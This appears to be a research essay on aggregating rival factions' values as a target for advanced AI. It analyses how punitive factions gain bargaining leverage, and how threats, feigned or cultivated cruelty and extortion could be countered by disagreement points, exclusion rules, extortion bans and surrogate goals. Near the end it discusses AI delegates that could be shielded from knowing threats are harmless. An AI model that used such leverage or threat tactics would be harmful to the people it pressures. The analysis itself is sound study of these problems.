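- The random dictator point is the average result of picking a theory by lottery, with chances equal to the theories' probabilities, and doing what it ranks highest.
- An outside reference point could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of a rival rule, maximising expected moral value. The version published in 2024 left the comparison open.

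Both proposals were meant for one person's uncertainty between moral theories, so they don't account for factions lying about what they want or changing themselves to get a better deal. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems reward voters for misrepresenting their preferences. The two say they can avoid such problems by stipulating what their imaginary delegates know, but nobody can do this for real factions.

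Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for an AI system acting on behalf of humanity as a whole. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to get one approved. The disagreement point is therefore inaction on whatever is in dispute. A punitive faction would struggle to get its punishment approved, but it might be able to block something that benefits the people it hates.

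Better information and longer reflection might also remove punitive wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study of how fanatical movements could shape the far future, warns against relying on this, because fanatics may still endorse their values afterwards.

The most recent of the four proposals is deep democracy. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) suggests aligning advanced AI systems to a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. This is supposed to prevent both dictatorship and a tyranny of the 51%. Whatever a person cares about would have some place in the long-term future, "no matter what it is", and this includes the values of people who care about making others suffer. Deep democracy is an ideal that various voting and bargaining methods approximate, so its disagreement point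 depends on which method people choose.

### Leverage without a threat

Suppose real factions form a parliament with 100 seats and use proportional-chances voting. One faction holds 5 seats, and its favoured policy is to punish a group it hates. The punishment is worth 20 to the faction and −1,000 to everyone else. The other 95 delegates favour a policy that is worth 0 to both sides.

Without a deal, the punishment has a 5% chance of winning the vote, so the rest expect to lose 50 and the faction expects to gain 1. Both sides benefit from any deal that costs the rest less than 50 and is worth more than 1 to the faction. If they can pay each other and value money alike, splitting the gain equally gives the faction 25.5, about 25 times what it could expect from the vote.

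Like all the other delegates, the faction only intends to vote for the policy it likes best. It has not threatened anyone. Its leverage comes from how much the others hate that policy. In the table, the policy is always worth 20 to the faction, and only the others' dislike of it changes.

| Cost of the faction's policy to the rest | Their expected loss without a deal | Payments that benefit both sides | Payment under an equal split |
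|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | None | None |
| 100 | 5 | Between 1 and 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | Between 1 and 50 | 25.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | Between 1 and 500 | 250.5 |

A faction of the same size that wanted something almost harmless would get no concessions. Proportional chances give both factions the same share of the votes, but others would concede far more to stop the more hated faction from getting what it wants.

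The two sides could also agree on a milder punishment instead of a payment. If it harmed the others by 40 and benefited the faction by 5, both sides would be better off than with the lottery. The example treats the other 95 delegates as a single party, but all of the harm might fall on a few people with little representation of their own. The remaining delegates might then readily agree to the milder punishment, since they would not suffer it.

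To avoid the risk that a lottery picks an option almost everyone rejects, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the person then takes the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would see through this, at least over time. Once the factions knew that the largest vote always won, the 95 delegates could ignore the demands of the other 5. They could also ignore 5 delegates who asked only for the freedom to practise their religion. The lottery protects that minority by giving the majority a reason to bargain with it, and the punitive faction gets its leverage in the same way.

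### Moving the disagreement point

An example from the discussion of John's proposal shows how much the outcome of Nash bargaining depends on the disagreement point. One worldview gives weight to everyone's suffering, and each additional sufferer counts as much as the last. The other has local concerns and gives no weight to immense suffering elsewhere. The choice is between two options, A and B. The table gives each worldview's gain over two possible disagreement points, listing the first worldview's gain first.

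| Disagreement point | Gains from A | Product for A | Gains from B | Product for B | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2, 10 | 20 | 4, 6 | 24 | B |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 | A |

Neither option has changed, and the first worldview still prefers B by 2 units. But the worst possible outcome is so bad for this worldview that avoiding it accounts for nearly all of its gain. Moving from B to A now reduces that gain by only 0.02% and raises the other worldview's by 50%. Because the Nash solution depends on proportional changes in gains, it is now A. People who care about the suffering of strangers lose influence when the disagreement point includes a lot of that suffering.

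The disagreement point doesn't have to be catastrophic to have this effect. If it became just over 1 unit worse for the first worldview and no worse for the second, the Nash solution would switch to A.

The same dependence appears in the five-seat example. Suppose the parties use the Nash solution and can pay each other. They might weight the two sides equally or in proportion to their seats, much as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight theories by probability. In the table, the anti-utopia point gives each side its payoff from whichever of the two policies is worse for it, before any payment.

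| If the parties don't agree | Result for the rest | Result for the faction | Payment with equal weights | Payment weighted by seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (worth 0 to both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery decides | −50 | 1 | 25.5 | 3.45 |
| Each side gets its worst result | −1,000 | 0 | 500 | 50 |

Weighting by seats reduces the payment a lot, but the faction still gains whenever disagreement exposes the others to its policy. If payments and compromises are impossible, the punishment may happen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved that with only two options and the anti-utopia point, their weighted solution matches the random dictator lottery. In this example, that lottery would give the punishment a 5% chance.

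Making the status quo the disagreement point removes the faction's leverage here, but it favours anyone who is content with how things are. They lose little if talks fail, so they can demand a lot for agreeing to a change. If punishment is already part of the status quo, the faction gains this advantage.

Another possibility is to let each faction spend its own share of the resources if they can't agree. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar split in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, for a donor who is unsure which moral theory to follow. The split is an appealing way for a donor to hedge, but among rival factions it would let the punitive one spend 5% of all the resources on punishment, and the others would have to make concessions to prevent this.

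### Options that nobody wants

An option can change the bargain even if no party would choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who has four applications for funding and is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total welfare. One version counts all sentient animals and the other counts only humans.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
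|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two views have equal weight and the disagreement point is the worst result for each. Without the rat experiment, this point is 10 for the view that counts all animals and 0 for the other. Eradicating the disease improves on these results by 5 and 9, and no other proposal or mixture of proposals has a higher product of gains. With the experiment on the list, the disagreement point for the view that counts all animals falls to −50. The product of gains is then 60 × 10 = 600 for the cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so the cash wins. The outcome is 5 worse for the view that counts all animals and 1 better for the other,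 because the list includes a proposal that neither view recommends funding.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that adding an option that is worse for everyone should not change the choice. They suggest calculating the worst results from the efficient options only, which leaves out the rat experiment and restores the original choice.

This repair works because neither party wants the rats to suffer. If one party enjoyed their suffering and rated the experiment at 12, the experiment would be efficient, since no other proposal is as good for that party. The disagreement point would drop to −50 again for the party that cares about animals, and the cash would win. Ignoring inefficient options can therefore remove leverage from a party that doesn't want the harm, but not from one that does.

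### Pressure, punishment and pretence

Whether a defence works may depend on why a faction proposes harm. The simplest motive is to put pressure on another faction. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the future effects of AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. She has no interest in the mistreatment itself, and wouldn't pursue it if Bob could never hand anything over.

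Under proportional-chances voting, a faction risks little by applying this kind of pressure. Suppose a faction with 5 seats favours a harmless policy worth 20 to it, and would lose 2 if the punishment won. It announces that it will vote for the punishment unless the others pay. If they refuse and it votes that way, it gives up an expected gain of 1 from the harmless policy and takes on an expected loss of 0.1 from the punishment. It therefore risks an expected loss of 1.1 for a chance of being paid up to 50. The faction bears the full loss from carrying out its threat only if it wins the lottery, whereas the threatener in the worked example bears it whenever the threat is carried out.

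A faction with a sincere punitive preference wants the harm itself, and would vote for the punishment even if nobody were watching or could offer it anything. The compensation is for giving up something it values, whereas Alice gives up nothing by leaving the animals alone.

Some factions may adopt a punitive preference because it benefits them. They can feign one by claiming that a punishment is worth 20 to them when it would actually leave them 2 worse off. They can also cultivate one by changing themselves until they want the punishment. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that groups may modify themselves to produce things that others consider bad unless those others give them more resources. A movement's leaders could do something similar by teaching their followers to hate.

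| Why the faction proposes harm | What the harm is worth to it | What it would do if nobody could ever pay it | What an accurate test of its present values would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| As pressure | −2 | Drop the proposal | It doesn't want the harm |
| From a sincere punitive preference | 20 | Pursue the harm anyway | It wants the harm |
| From a feigned preference | −2, though it claims 20 | Drop the proposal | It doesn't want the harm |
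| From a cultivated preference | 20, after changing itself | Have no reason to change itself, but pursue the harm once it has | It wants the harm |

An accurate test of people's values would expose a feigned preference but not a cultivated one. To tell a cultivated preference from a sincere one, others would need to know how the faction came to have it. Cultivation can also be unplanned. Kovařík's merchants could prosper because they happened to hire stubborn guards, and a faction that happens to be vindictive might likewise win better deals and attract imitators. A faction can also have mixed motives, as when it exaggerates a real but mild grudge.

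A faction has a reason to appear punitive, because others are then more likely to believe its threats. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a hate-filled fanatic who threatens to start a world war is more believable than an affable prime minister who does the same. If the procedure for combining values gives more weight to stronger wishes, a faction also gains by exaggerating how much it wants punishment.

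### How common punitive preferences are

The most relevant survey, from the same study of fanaticism, covered 1,084 people. Respondents counted as supporting eternal punishment only if they agreed that, if there were no hell, people should make one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this fate. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

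Careless answers probably don't explain these figures. "Forever" was the last of eleven options, so someone answering at random would rarely meet all three conditions. The researchers also excluded people who failed two attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave inconsistent answers, and the overall share hardly changed when they stopped excluding people for failing the attention checks. But the exclusions removed almost two thirds of the original 2,980 participants, and the rest may not represent their countries. Only about 180 remained per country on average, so chance could move each figure by 5 or 6 percentage points. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that such preferences are not rare than it is of differences between countries.

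Questions about what people deserve can give higher figures, but they don't measure whether people want the punishment to happen. Earls (2021), writing for the polling organisation Lifeway Research, reports that the share of Americans who agree that even the smallest sin deserves everlasting punishment ranges from 18% among those aged 65 and over to 32% among those aged 35 to 49. Someone can hold this belief as a matter of doctrine and still hope that every sinner escapes punishment. The survey of 1,084 people comes closer to measuring a punitive preference because its question was whether we should create the punishment.

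Neither survey measures what people would give up to see others punished. A person who agrees that we should create hell might abandon the idea for a small payment, or on learning what it would involve. The respondents also wouldn't form a single faction, because they disagree about who is evil and some would want to punish one another. But a faction can have leverage with fewer than 11% of the seats. In the five-seat example, even one seat would create a 1% chance of the punishment and an expected loss of 10 for the others.

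### What carried-out threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats because they place much of their hope for the future in moral trade. In moral trade, groups with different values exchange things that matter more to one side than to the other. For example, a group with conventional values might shape the Milky Way as it likes while a group of utilitarians takes the other galaxies within reach. Each could get nearly everything it wants, even if one group were much smaller. But groups that can make binding agreements to trade may also be able to make binding threats.

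Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger by supposing that 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats. Let s be that share, and let w be how many times more a unit of resources counts when someone uses it to produce the worst things than when someone uses it to produce the best. As a fraction of the best possible future, the value of the future is then

(1 − s) − ws.

Suppose s is 1%. If good and bad things weigh equally, w is 1 and the future keeps 98% of its possible value. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worth −1% of its possible value, which is worse than nothing. Half the value is lost when w is 49, and all of it when w is 99.

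w might be high because some moral views hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. It might also be high because terrible things might take fewer resources to produce than equally good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy or withhold something good, because a threatener can usually apply more pressure with the same resources by threatening a specific harm.

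The damage also depends on whether value has an upper limit and on how a moral view combines good and bad things. If it adds them together before applying the limit, extra good things can make up for some bad ones. If it counts them separately, good things can't make up for any more bad ones once their value reaches its limit. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts for a future in which carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. They call a future mostly great if it achieves most of the value it could have.

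| Upper limit on value? | How the view treats good and bad things | Prospect of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adds them together, with bad things not much heavier | Likely |
| Yes | Adds them together, with bad things much heavier | Unlikely |
| Yes | Counts them separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less |
| No | Bad things not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Bad things much heavier | Unlikely |

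The uncertain case has another cause besides threats. Groups that always want more resources, however many they have, may find few trades that benefit both sides. If something prevented harmful threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect trade to fall short only for views that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

These verdicts concern threats, but the arithmetic would be the same if a faction spent 1% of resources on punishments it wanted for their own sake. The study of fanaticism raises a similar worry about fanatics who permanently control 1% of the accessible universe.

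Even threats that nobody carries out could be harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. They doubt that a legal system would reliably prevent this, because the factions might not agree on one or keep to it. Existing laws against extortion and blackmail cover threats of crimes and some other harms, but not every way of making the world worse by someone else's standards. In many places, for instance, Alice could legally do things to animals that would horrify Bob.

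Moorhouse and MacAskill say very little has been written publicly about such threats, and list only a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk and Baumann's first post on surrogate goals. They leave out technical work such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper, which covers bargaining in general rather than rival moral views. They think people hesitate to publish because learning about threats can make threats more likely. They say they have not studied the question deeply, and they don't estimate what share of resources carried-out threats would consume.

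## Whether refusing threats works against punitive factions

The designer of a procedure for combining values can refuse threats on behalf of every faction at once by fixing a disagreement point that no faction can make worse for the others. This works best against a faction that proposes harm only to apply pressure.

If a lottery decides the outcome when talks fail, the faction with 5 of the 100 seats can pressure the others by threatening to vote for the punishment unless they pay. If the designer instead rules that everyone keeps what they had on a date before the talks began, failure is worth 0 to the others however the faction votes. They then have no reason to pay, so the faction gains nothing by making the threat. The date must come before the talks because a faction could otherwise seize something during them and demand payment for returning it.

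Refusing threats is harder for a lone target than for the designer, because the target must convince each threatener that it will later act against its own interest. The designer makes the rule before any threat exists and doesn't have to sacrifice anything later to uphold it. All the factions learn the rule at the same time, so there is no race to commit first. They also share one disagreement point, which removes one source of conflict between rival theories of fairness. No one has to tell a threat from hard bargaining, because rejecting a deal has the same result whatever the reason.

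### Power outside the procedure

This protection fails if a faction can do harm that the procedure doesn't control. Suppose two factions must divide one unit and the rules give each nothing if they disagree, but one has an army it could use outside the procedure if talks fail. If threatening to use the army would get that faction 0.7, as a threat did in the earlier Nash bargaining example, it has a reason to reject an equal split, whatever disagreement point the designer writes into the rules.

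Armed factions may still prefer a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that groups with different values can each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. But the deal must reflect their chances in a fight. If war would destroy a fifth of the unit and the stronger faction would win 70% of the time, the stronger expects 0.56 from fighting and the weaker 0.24. Both would gain from a split of 0.6 and 0.4, but the stronger faction would reject an equal split. The designer therefore has to fix the disagreement point before any faction is strong enough to reject it, or have enough force to uphold it afterwards.

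### When a faction wants the harm itself

Refusal works by making threats unprofitable, so it can't deter a faction that would do the harm even if it had no chance of winning concessions. A fixed disagreement point still helps if the faction needs the others' agreement to carry out the punishment. If it can act alone, or might win a lottery that would let it carry out the punishment, the others may want to offer it concessions not to.

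The ROSE value limits that payment but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, Alice pays Bob to take an action worth 9 to her and 1 to him. ROSE gives him the most he could get by pursuing his own interest. When harming her is worth nothing to him, that is 4, which leaves her 6. The harmful action is worth -20 to her. If he enjoys her suffering enough to value that action at 8, he gets 8 and she gets 2. This result is calculated from the published formula and isn't itself a published finding.

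| What harming Alice is worth to Bob | Alice's payment under ROSE | Bob's ROSE value | Alice's ROSE value | Alice's CoCo value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | −9 |
| 12 | 11 | 12 | −2 | −11 |
| 30 | 29 | 30 | −20 | −20 |

Alice does better under ROSE than under the CoCo value unless Bob places an extremely high value on harming her. If he values it at 30, she pays so much that she might as well let him harm her. But if he values it at 8, she pays 7 under ROSE whether she would lose 20 or 200 from the harm, because the payment depends on how much he wants to harm her.

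The same is true of the five-seat faction when it sincerely wants the punishment. If the others can respond only by paying, ROSE sets the payment at 1, which is what the faction's chance in the lottery is worth to it. An equal split of the gain would set the payment at 25.5. The ROSE payment would still be 1 if the punishment were ten times worse for its victims.

Compensating people for giving up something they value is often reasonable. If Bob wanted to hold a noisy party, few people would object to Alice paying him to cancel it. The formula compensates him in the same way for giving up his enjoyment of her suffering.

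### Claiming or cultivating a taste for harm

Suppose Bob gets nothing from harming Alice but tells her that it is worth 8 to him. If she believes him, she pays him 7 instead of 3, and his payoff rises from 4 to 8. If she doesn't, he can still get 4 by taking his favourite harmless action, so he loses nothing by lying unless somebody penalises him for it.

Bob could gain the same 4 without lying by teaching himself to enjoy Alice's suffering. He would gain even by his old standards, because he would receive a payment of 7 and an action worth 1. But this is more dangerous for Alice, because if she refuses to pay, Bob will harm her, whereas he would have no reason to if he were only lying.

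Refusal can deter Bob from acquiring the taste for punishing Alice in the first place. Suppose Alice announces she will never pay anyone more than 3. A Bob without the taste has no reason to claim or cultivate it, but one who already has it will still harm her. If she is willing to pay 7, every Bob has a reason to demand it, and she keeps 2 each time. If she refuses, she keeps 6 when Bob doesn't want to harm her and loses 20 when he does. Refusing is better for her on average if fewer than about 15% of the people she meets had the taste to begin with.

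### What voting theory says about honesty

A procedure under which no faction could gain by lying about its preferences would at least remove the incentive to feign punitive ones. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that ordinary voting can't guarantee this. It covers rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If more than two options can win, either a single voter always decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

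For example, suppose 100 delegates rank three options: making no concession to a faction, paying it, and carrying out the punishment. An option gets 2 points for each first-place ranking and 1 for each second-place ranking. Sixty-six delegates rank no concession first, payment second and punishment last. The faction's 34 delegates want the payment most and the punishment least. If they vote honestly, no concession beats payment by 166 points to 134. If they pretend to prefer the punishment to no concession, no concession drops to 132 points and payment wins with 134. The punishment gets only 34 points, so the faction doesn't risk having it carried out.

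The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or how much a faction could gain from them. It also doesn't cover lotteries such as proportional-chances voting, where a delegate can do no better than vote for their real favourite unless the factions bargain beforehand.

Procedures that use money can also avoid the theorem, because their designers can assume that everyone prefers more money to less. Suppose a procedure controls Bob's actions, chooses the one with the highest reported total, and charges each party for the loss its presence causes the other, with neither party receiving the money. Bob gets the action worth 1 to him whether he reports valuing the harm at 0 or 8, so he gains nothing by lying. If he exaggerated enough to have the harm chosen, he would have to pay 29 for it. But Alice pays 7 if he reports 8, and only 3 if he reports 0. Honest reporting therefore doesn't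 protect her from paying more when Bob sincerely values the harm, even if he cultivated that taste, since he can then report it truthfully.

### Giving cruelty no weight

Another approach is to stop counting enjoyment of other people's suffering as a benefit. The economist Amartya Sen compared two cases to argue that the source of a benefit matters. In one, a government redistributes money from a rich person to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person is equally well off in both cases, a theory that looks only at levels of well-being must rate the two cases as equally good.

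Chang (2000) uses this example in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* to defend leaving some satisfactions out of the total. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our moral duties rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. In his view, a malicious person stays in the moral community, and their other wishes still count.

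The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude a wider range of preferences. He would count only personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and not external preferences, which concern what other people should have. A white applicant might support racial segregation at a law school because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's reason is that if external preferences counted, a person's prospects would depend on how much others respected or liked them. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* also excludes all external preferences from the total used to judge what is best for society.

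Either exclusion returns Alice and Bob to 6 and 4, so Bob gains nothing by claiming to enjoy Alice's suffering or by learning to enjoy it. Nobody has to find out when or why he came to enjoy it.

Giving these desires less weight would not be enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting all desires by arguing that no real Nazi's hatred was strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang replies that many people with weaker desires could together outweigh it. If torture lowers the victim's welfare by 1,000 units and raises each spectator's by 1, then 1,001 spectators would make the total positive. Counting their pleasure at 1% of its value only raises the number needed to 100,001.

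Voters can also still act on a preference that the calculation excludes. If the five-seat faction can vote for the punishment, the punishment still has a 5% chance in the lottery. Dworkin recognised that votes mix personal and external preferences inseparably, and he defended individual rights as a remedy. Rights put some options beyond any majority's reach, whatever its reasons. The designer could likewise remove the punishment from the list of options, which would also stop a faction that disguised its hatred as a desire for the victims' land.

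### Objections to exclusion

Dworkin called counting people's external preferences a form of double counting. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, because it fails to give those people's wishes equal consideration. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase assumes what it is supposed to prove, but supports excluding these preferences for a different reason. If a procedure gives everyone's wishes equal weight because people matter equally, that is a reason for it to disregard wishes that deny this equality. Counting them would make the result depend on how popular hatred is, though it would not be a logical contradiction.

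Exclusion also gives power to whoever decides what counts as malice. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in an essay for Forethought that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A majority could do this more easily if it could dismiss the minority's values as malicious. Harsanyi himself held that nobody may define a competent adult's interests by values other than that person's own. Chang answers that this principle protects people's choices about their own lives, whereas the exclusion applies to their wishes about other people's lives. Defining the excluded preferences in advance would leave less room for abuse than letting officials judge each faction's motives.

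Harsanyi would also disregard "spurious" preferences, such as fashionable tastes that people persuade themselves they have. This might exclude a hatred that a faction only half feels, but probably not one it has fully cultivated, because Harsanyi accepts that someone who has learned to enjoy caviar really does benefit from eating it. A cultivated hatred must therefore be excluded because of what the faction wants rather than how it came to want it.

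The line between just punishment and cruelty is harder to draw. Most people want murderers to go to prison, but Dworkin's rule excludes that wish because the wish concerns what happens to others. Potential victims' interest in their own safety could still justify prison, but not suffering that protects nobody. People who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer would say that the rule therefore leaves out part of justice.

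Excluding only malice would avoid this problem if someone could reliably tell malice from a sense of justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which people make others worse off at a cost to themselves, and distinguishes this spite from punishing people who violate social norms. An experimenter can isolate spite by setting up a game in which the victim has done nothing wrong, but this is harder outside the laboratory because a faction that hates a group will usually accuse it of some wrongdoing.

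Dworkin's wider rule avoids judging motives, but it also excludes kindness. Chang points out that if environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their moral beliefs, the rule implies that their satisfaction shouldn't count and that a planner has some reason to make them recycle less. Chang would count moral beliefs when they shape what people want for their own lives and exclude them when people try to impose them on others. His version still excludes concern for strangers and animals. If a procedure ignored people's concern for animals and gave the animals' own interests no weight, nothing in it would count against mistreating them.

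The excluded factions may also reject the result. They keep their votes and their influence over everything except the punishment, and that may be enough for a faction with many other aims. But if Bob values the harm at 8 and can act alone, he won't accept 4 just because the procedure ignores his pleasure. Unless the others can stop him, they will have to compensate him. Exclusion also departs from the ideal of deep democracy, which gives some weight to whatever people value.

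### Banning extortion

A law against extortion could deter threats even when targets are willing to concede. In the worked example, the threatener gains 4 on average if half of all targets concede, so an expected penalty above 4 would make the threat unprofitable. A penalty above 10 would deter it even if every target conceded. However, targets who have conceded may be afraid to report the threat, which lowers the expected penalty.

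The law would also have to cover threats to do legal things, such as Alice's threat to mistreat animals. Some legal systems already do this to a limited extent. The UK Supreme Court has recognised that threatening a lawful act can amount to duress in some circumstances, including blackmail. A wider ban would need a definition of extortion that excludes ordinary hard bargaining.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their essay for Forethought that factions might not agree to such a law. Whether they agree may depend on what they know about their future power. In the worked example, a faction that is equally likely to gain 4 as a threatener or lose 20 as a target expects to lose 8, so it would welcome a ban. A faction would oppose the ban only if it were more than five-sixths sure of being the threatener. It could be that confident if it cared about little that others could attack, or already had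 the strongest army.

The other factions could offer to compensate a faction that is reluctant to sign the ban, since they would gain more from it than the reluctant faction would lose. But this would reward the ability to make threats and encourage others to acquire it. A faction that signed while it was weak might also withdraw once it became strong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would help to preserve a ban but wouldn't persuade a reluctant faction to sign one. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

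A faction that wants to harm others as an end in itself makes no demand, so a law against extortion doesn't apply to it. Only a ban on the harm would stop it, and the faction has even less reason to agree to that ban than to the extortion law.

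## Whether surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements work between factions

Refusing threats doesn't stop a faction that wants the harm for its own sake, but a surrogate goal or a safe Pareto improvement might make the harm less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the closest published example, in which two parties, A and B, negotiate over a successor AI's values. They submit their programs to a central server simultaneously, so neither can adjust to the other. A's program demands a 50% share, and B's demands 80%, backed by a doomsday device.

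Renegotiation removes the device but not the dispute. A and B still want incompatible shares, and they still fight for control.

They could go further by simulating the war and honouring the result. If A and B are as strong as the two armed factions in the earlier example, A would win a real war 70% of the time and could expect 56% of the prize, while B could expect 24%. An accurate simulation would raise their expected shares to 70% and 30%, because none of the prize would be destroyed.

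A and B have settled values and can read each other's programs. No published work applies SPIs to a procedure that combines the values of many human factions. The conclusions and calculations about factions below are therefore inferences from theory about simpler cases.

### What human factions can and can't do

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates have public, binding instructions and no interests that conflict with their principals'. Faction leaders seldom fit this description. Outsiders can read a party's manifesto, but they can't rule out private promises to its supporters. Leaders also want to keep their positions, and members can replace them. If a head of state commits to a suicidal war, a coup may prevent the war. A commitment to treat a harmless clash as seriously as a war is just as fragile, because the next leader may ignore it.

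A faction also can't adopt a surrogate goal at will. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann asked why others might doubt such a goal but set human psychology aside. For a human faction, psychology is the main difficulty. Its leaders can announce that it now wants to prevent platinum spheres, but its members won't be upset when somebody makes one.

Groups sometimes revise their values. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The announcement changed the rule at once, but a threatener would want to know how members felt that year, not how their descendants would feel. The surrounding society also already held the new value,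 and a surrogate goal lacks that support.

A faction could instead adopt a concession-equivalent policy, which only requires it to respond to harmless threats as it would to harmful ones. Its members would then have to hand over something valuable to prevent an event they know is harmless, and many would probably vote to end the policy.

The faction's demands must also stay the same once its members know that failure will be less bad for them. Suppose B is sure to get 50% if it asks for 50%, and gets 0 if bargaining fails and the doomsday device is used. Demanding 80% is then better for B on average only if A gives in more than 62.5% of the time. If failure instead leads to a war from which B expects 24%, that threshold falls to about 46%. If it leads to a simulated war worth 30% to B, the threshold falls to 40%.

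Foreknowledge independence would require B to choose its demand as if it knew that A would reject the scheme. This would be especially hard for human factions, because a procedure for combining a whole population's values would need public debate before it was adopted. Voters would then choose their leaders knowing that failure had become less harmful, and might choose tougher ones. Like Kovařík's merchants with their stubborn guards, they could do this without intending to exploit the scheme.

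### Agreeing on one improvement

An SPI for many factions may be easier to find than to agree on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld worked out when an SPI exists for any number of players who settle their dispute through a token game and can pay each other depending on its result. One always exists if the total payoff in every default outcome is below the largest possible total. For example, if ten factions could reach a total of 100 but no default outcome gives them more than 90, they can add 1 to every faction's payoff in every outcome.

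The condition is stricter if some default outcomes already reach the largest total. At least one faction must then get the same payoff in all of those outcomes. This payoff must be the highest or lowest that the faction could get by default, and the faction must have some other possible payoff that the scheme can improve.

These results assume that players can pay each other any amount without loss and that everyone values the payments equally. Factions with different moral views may have no such means of payment.

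Even with a shared currency, the ten factions could divide the extra 10 in many ways, and each would prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and examined how hard it was to choose among the available safe Pareto improvements. Allowing payments tended to make the choice harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. They didn't test games with more than two players, where more parties could hold out for a better share.

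Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that players in a symmetric game might naturally settle on a safe Pareto improvement that treats them alike. But factions differ in size, so it isn't obvious what treating them alike would mean. If a faction with 5 seats and another with 95 have 10 units to share, an equal split gives each 5, while a split by seats gives them 0.5 and 9.5. Equal shares would also reward a faction for breaking up into several smaller ones.

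Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme in which the players first sell a security to an outsider and share the proceeds equally. The players then always carry out an outcome with the largest total payoff, and use payments to give each player what it would have received by default, as determined by the token game. Whatever is left goes to the holder of the security. In one version of Chicken, the security pays 24 if both drivers would have crashed and nothing otherwise. If each driver would go straight with probability 1/6, they would crash with probability 1/36, so the security is worth about 0.67.

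This works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary, but the buyer must have no influence over how the players bargain. Factions within one country might find such a buyer abroad, but if the procedure covered all of humanity, there would be no outsider to act as the buyer.

### What AI delegates could add

AI delegates could remove some of these obstacles. Other parties might be able to inspect a delegate's instructions, which they can't do with a politician's intentions. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent delegates to have plenty of time to search for deals that benefit everyone, using resources worth far less than the gains.

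Delegates could also respond to harmless threats more consistently than people. In the three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, the model that decides whether to concede never sees that the real threat is harmless, and a language model can start each conversation without any memory of the last. A government could try to copy this by having one official translate threats for an isolated negotiator, but the negotiator would remember earlier conversations and soon guess what was going on.

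Negotiations between factions would be much more complicated than the experiment, in which the models could only concede or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a delegate with more options, such as writing to the police, would need an extra step to turn its response to the imagined threat into a suitable response to the real one. A faction's delegate might propose a compromise or look for allies, and it isn't clear how to translate those responses.

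AI delegates can't guarantee that the people they represent will accept the result. If B's delegate loses a simulated war, B's members must give up a prize they could still fight for. The delegate may be able to prove that it will honour the result, but B's soldiers can't prove that they will. B's promise to accept the result would be more credible if AI systems also controlled its weapons, but B would then have to trust those systems with its survival.

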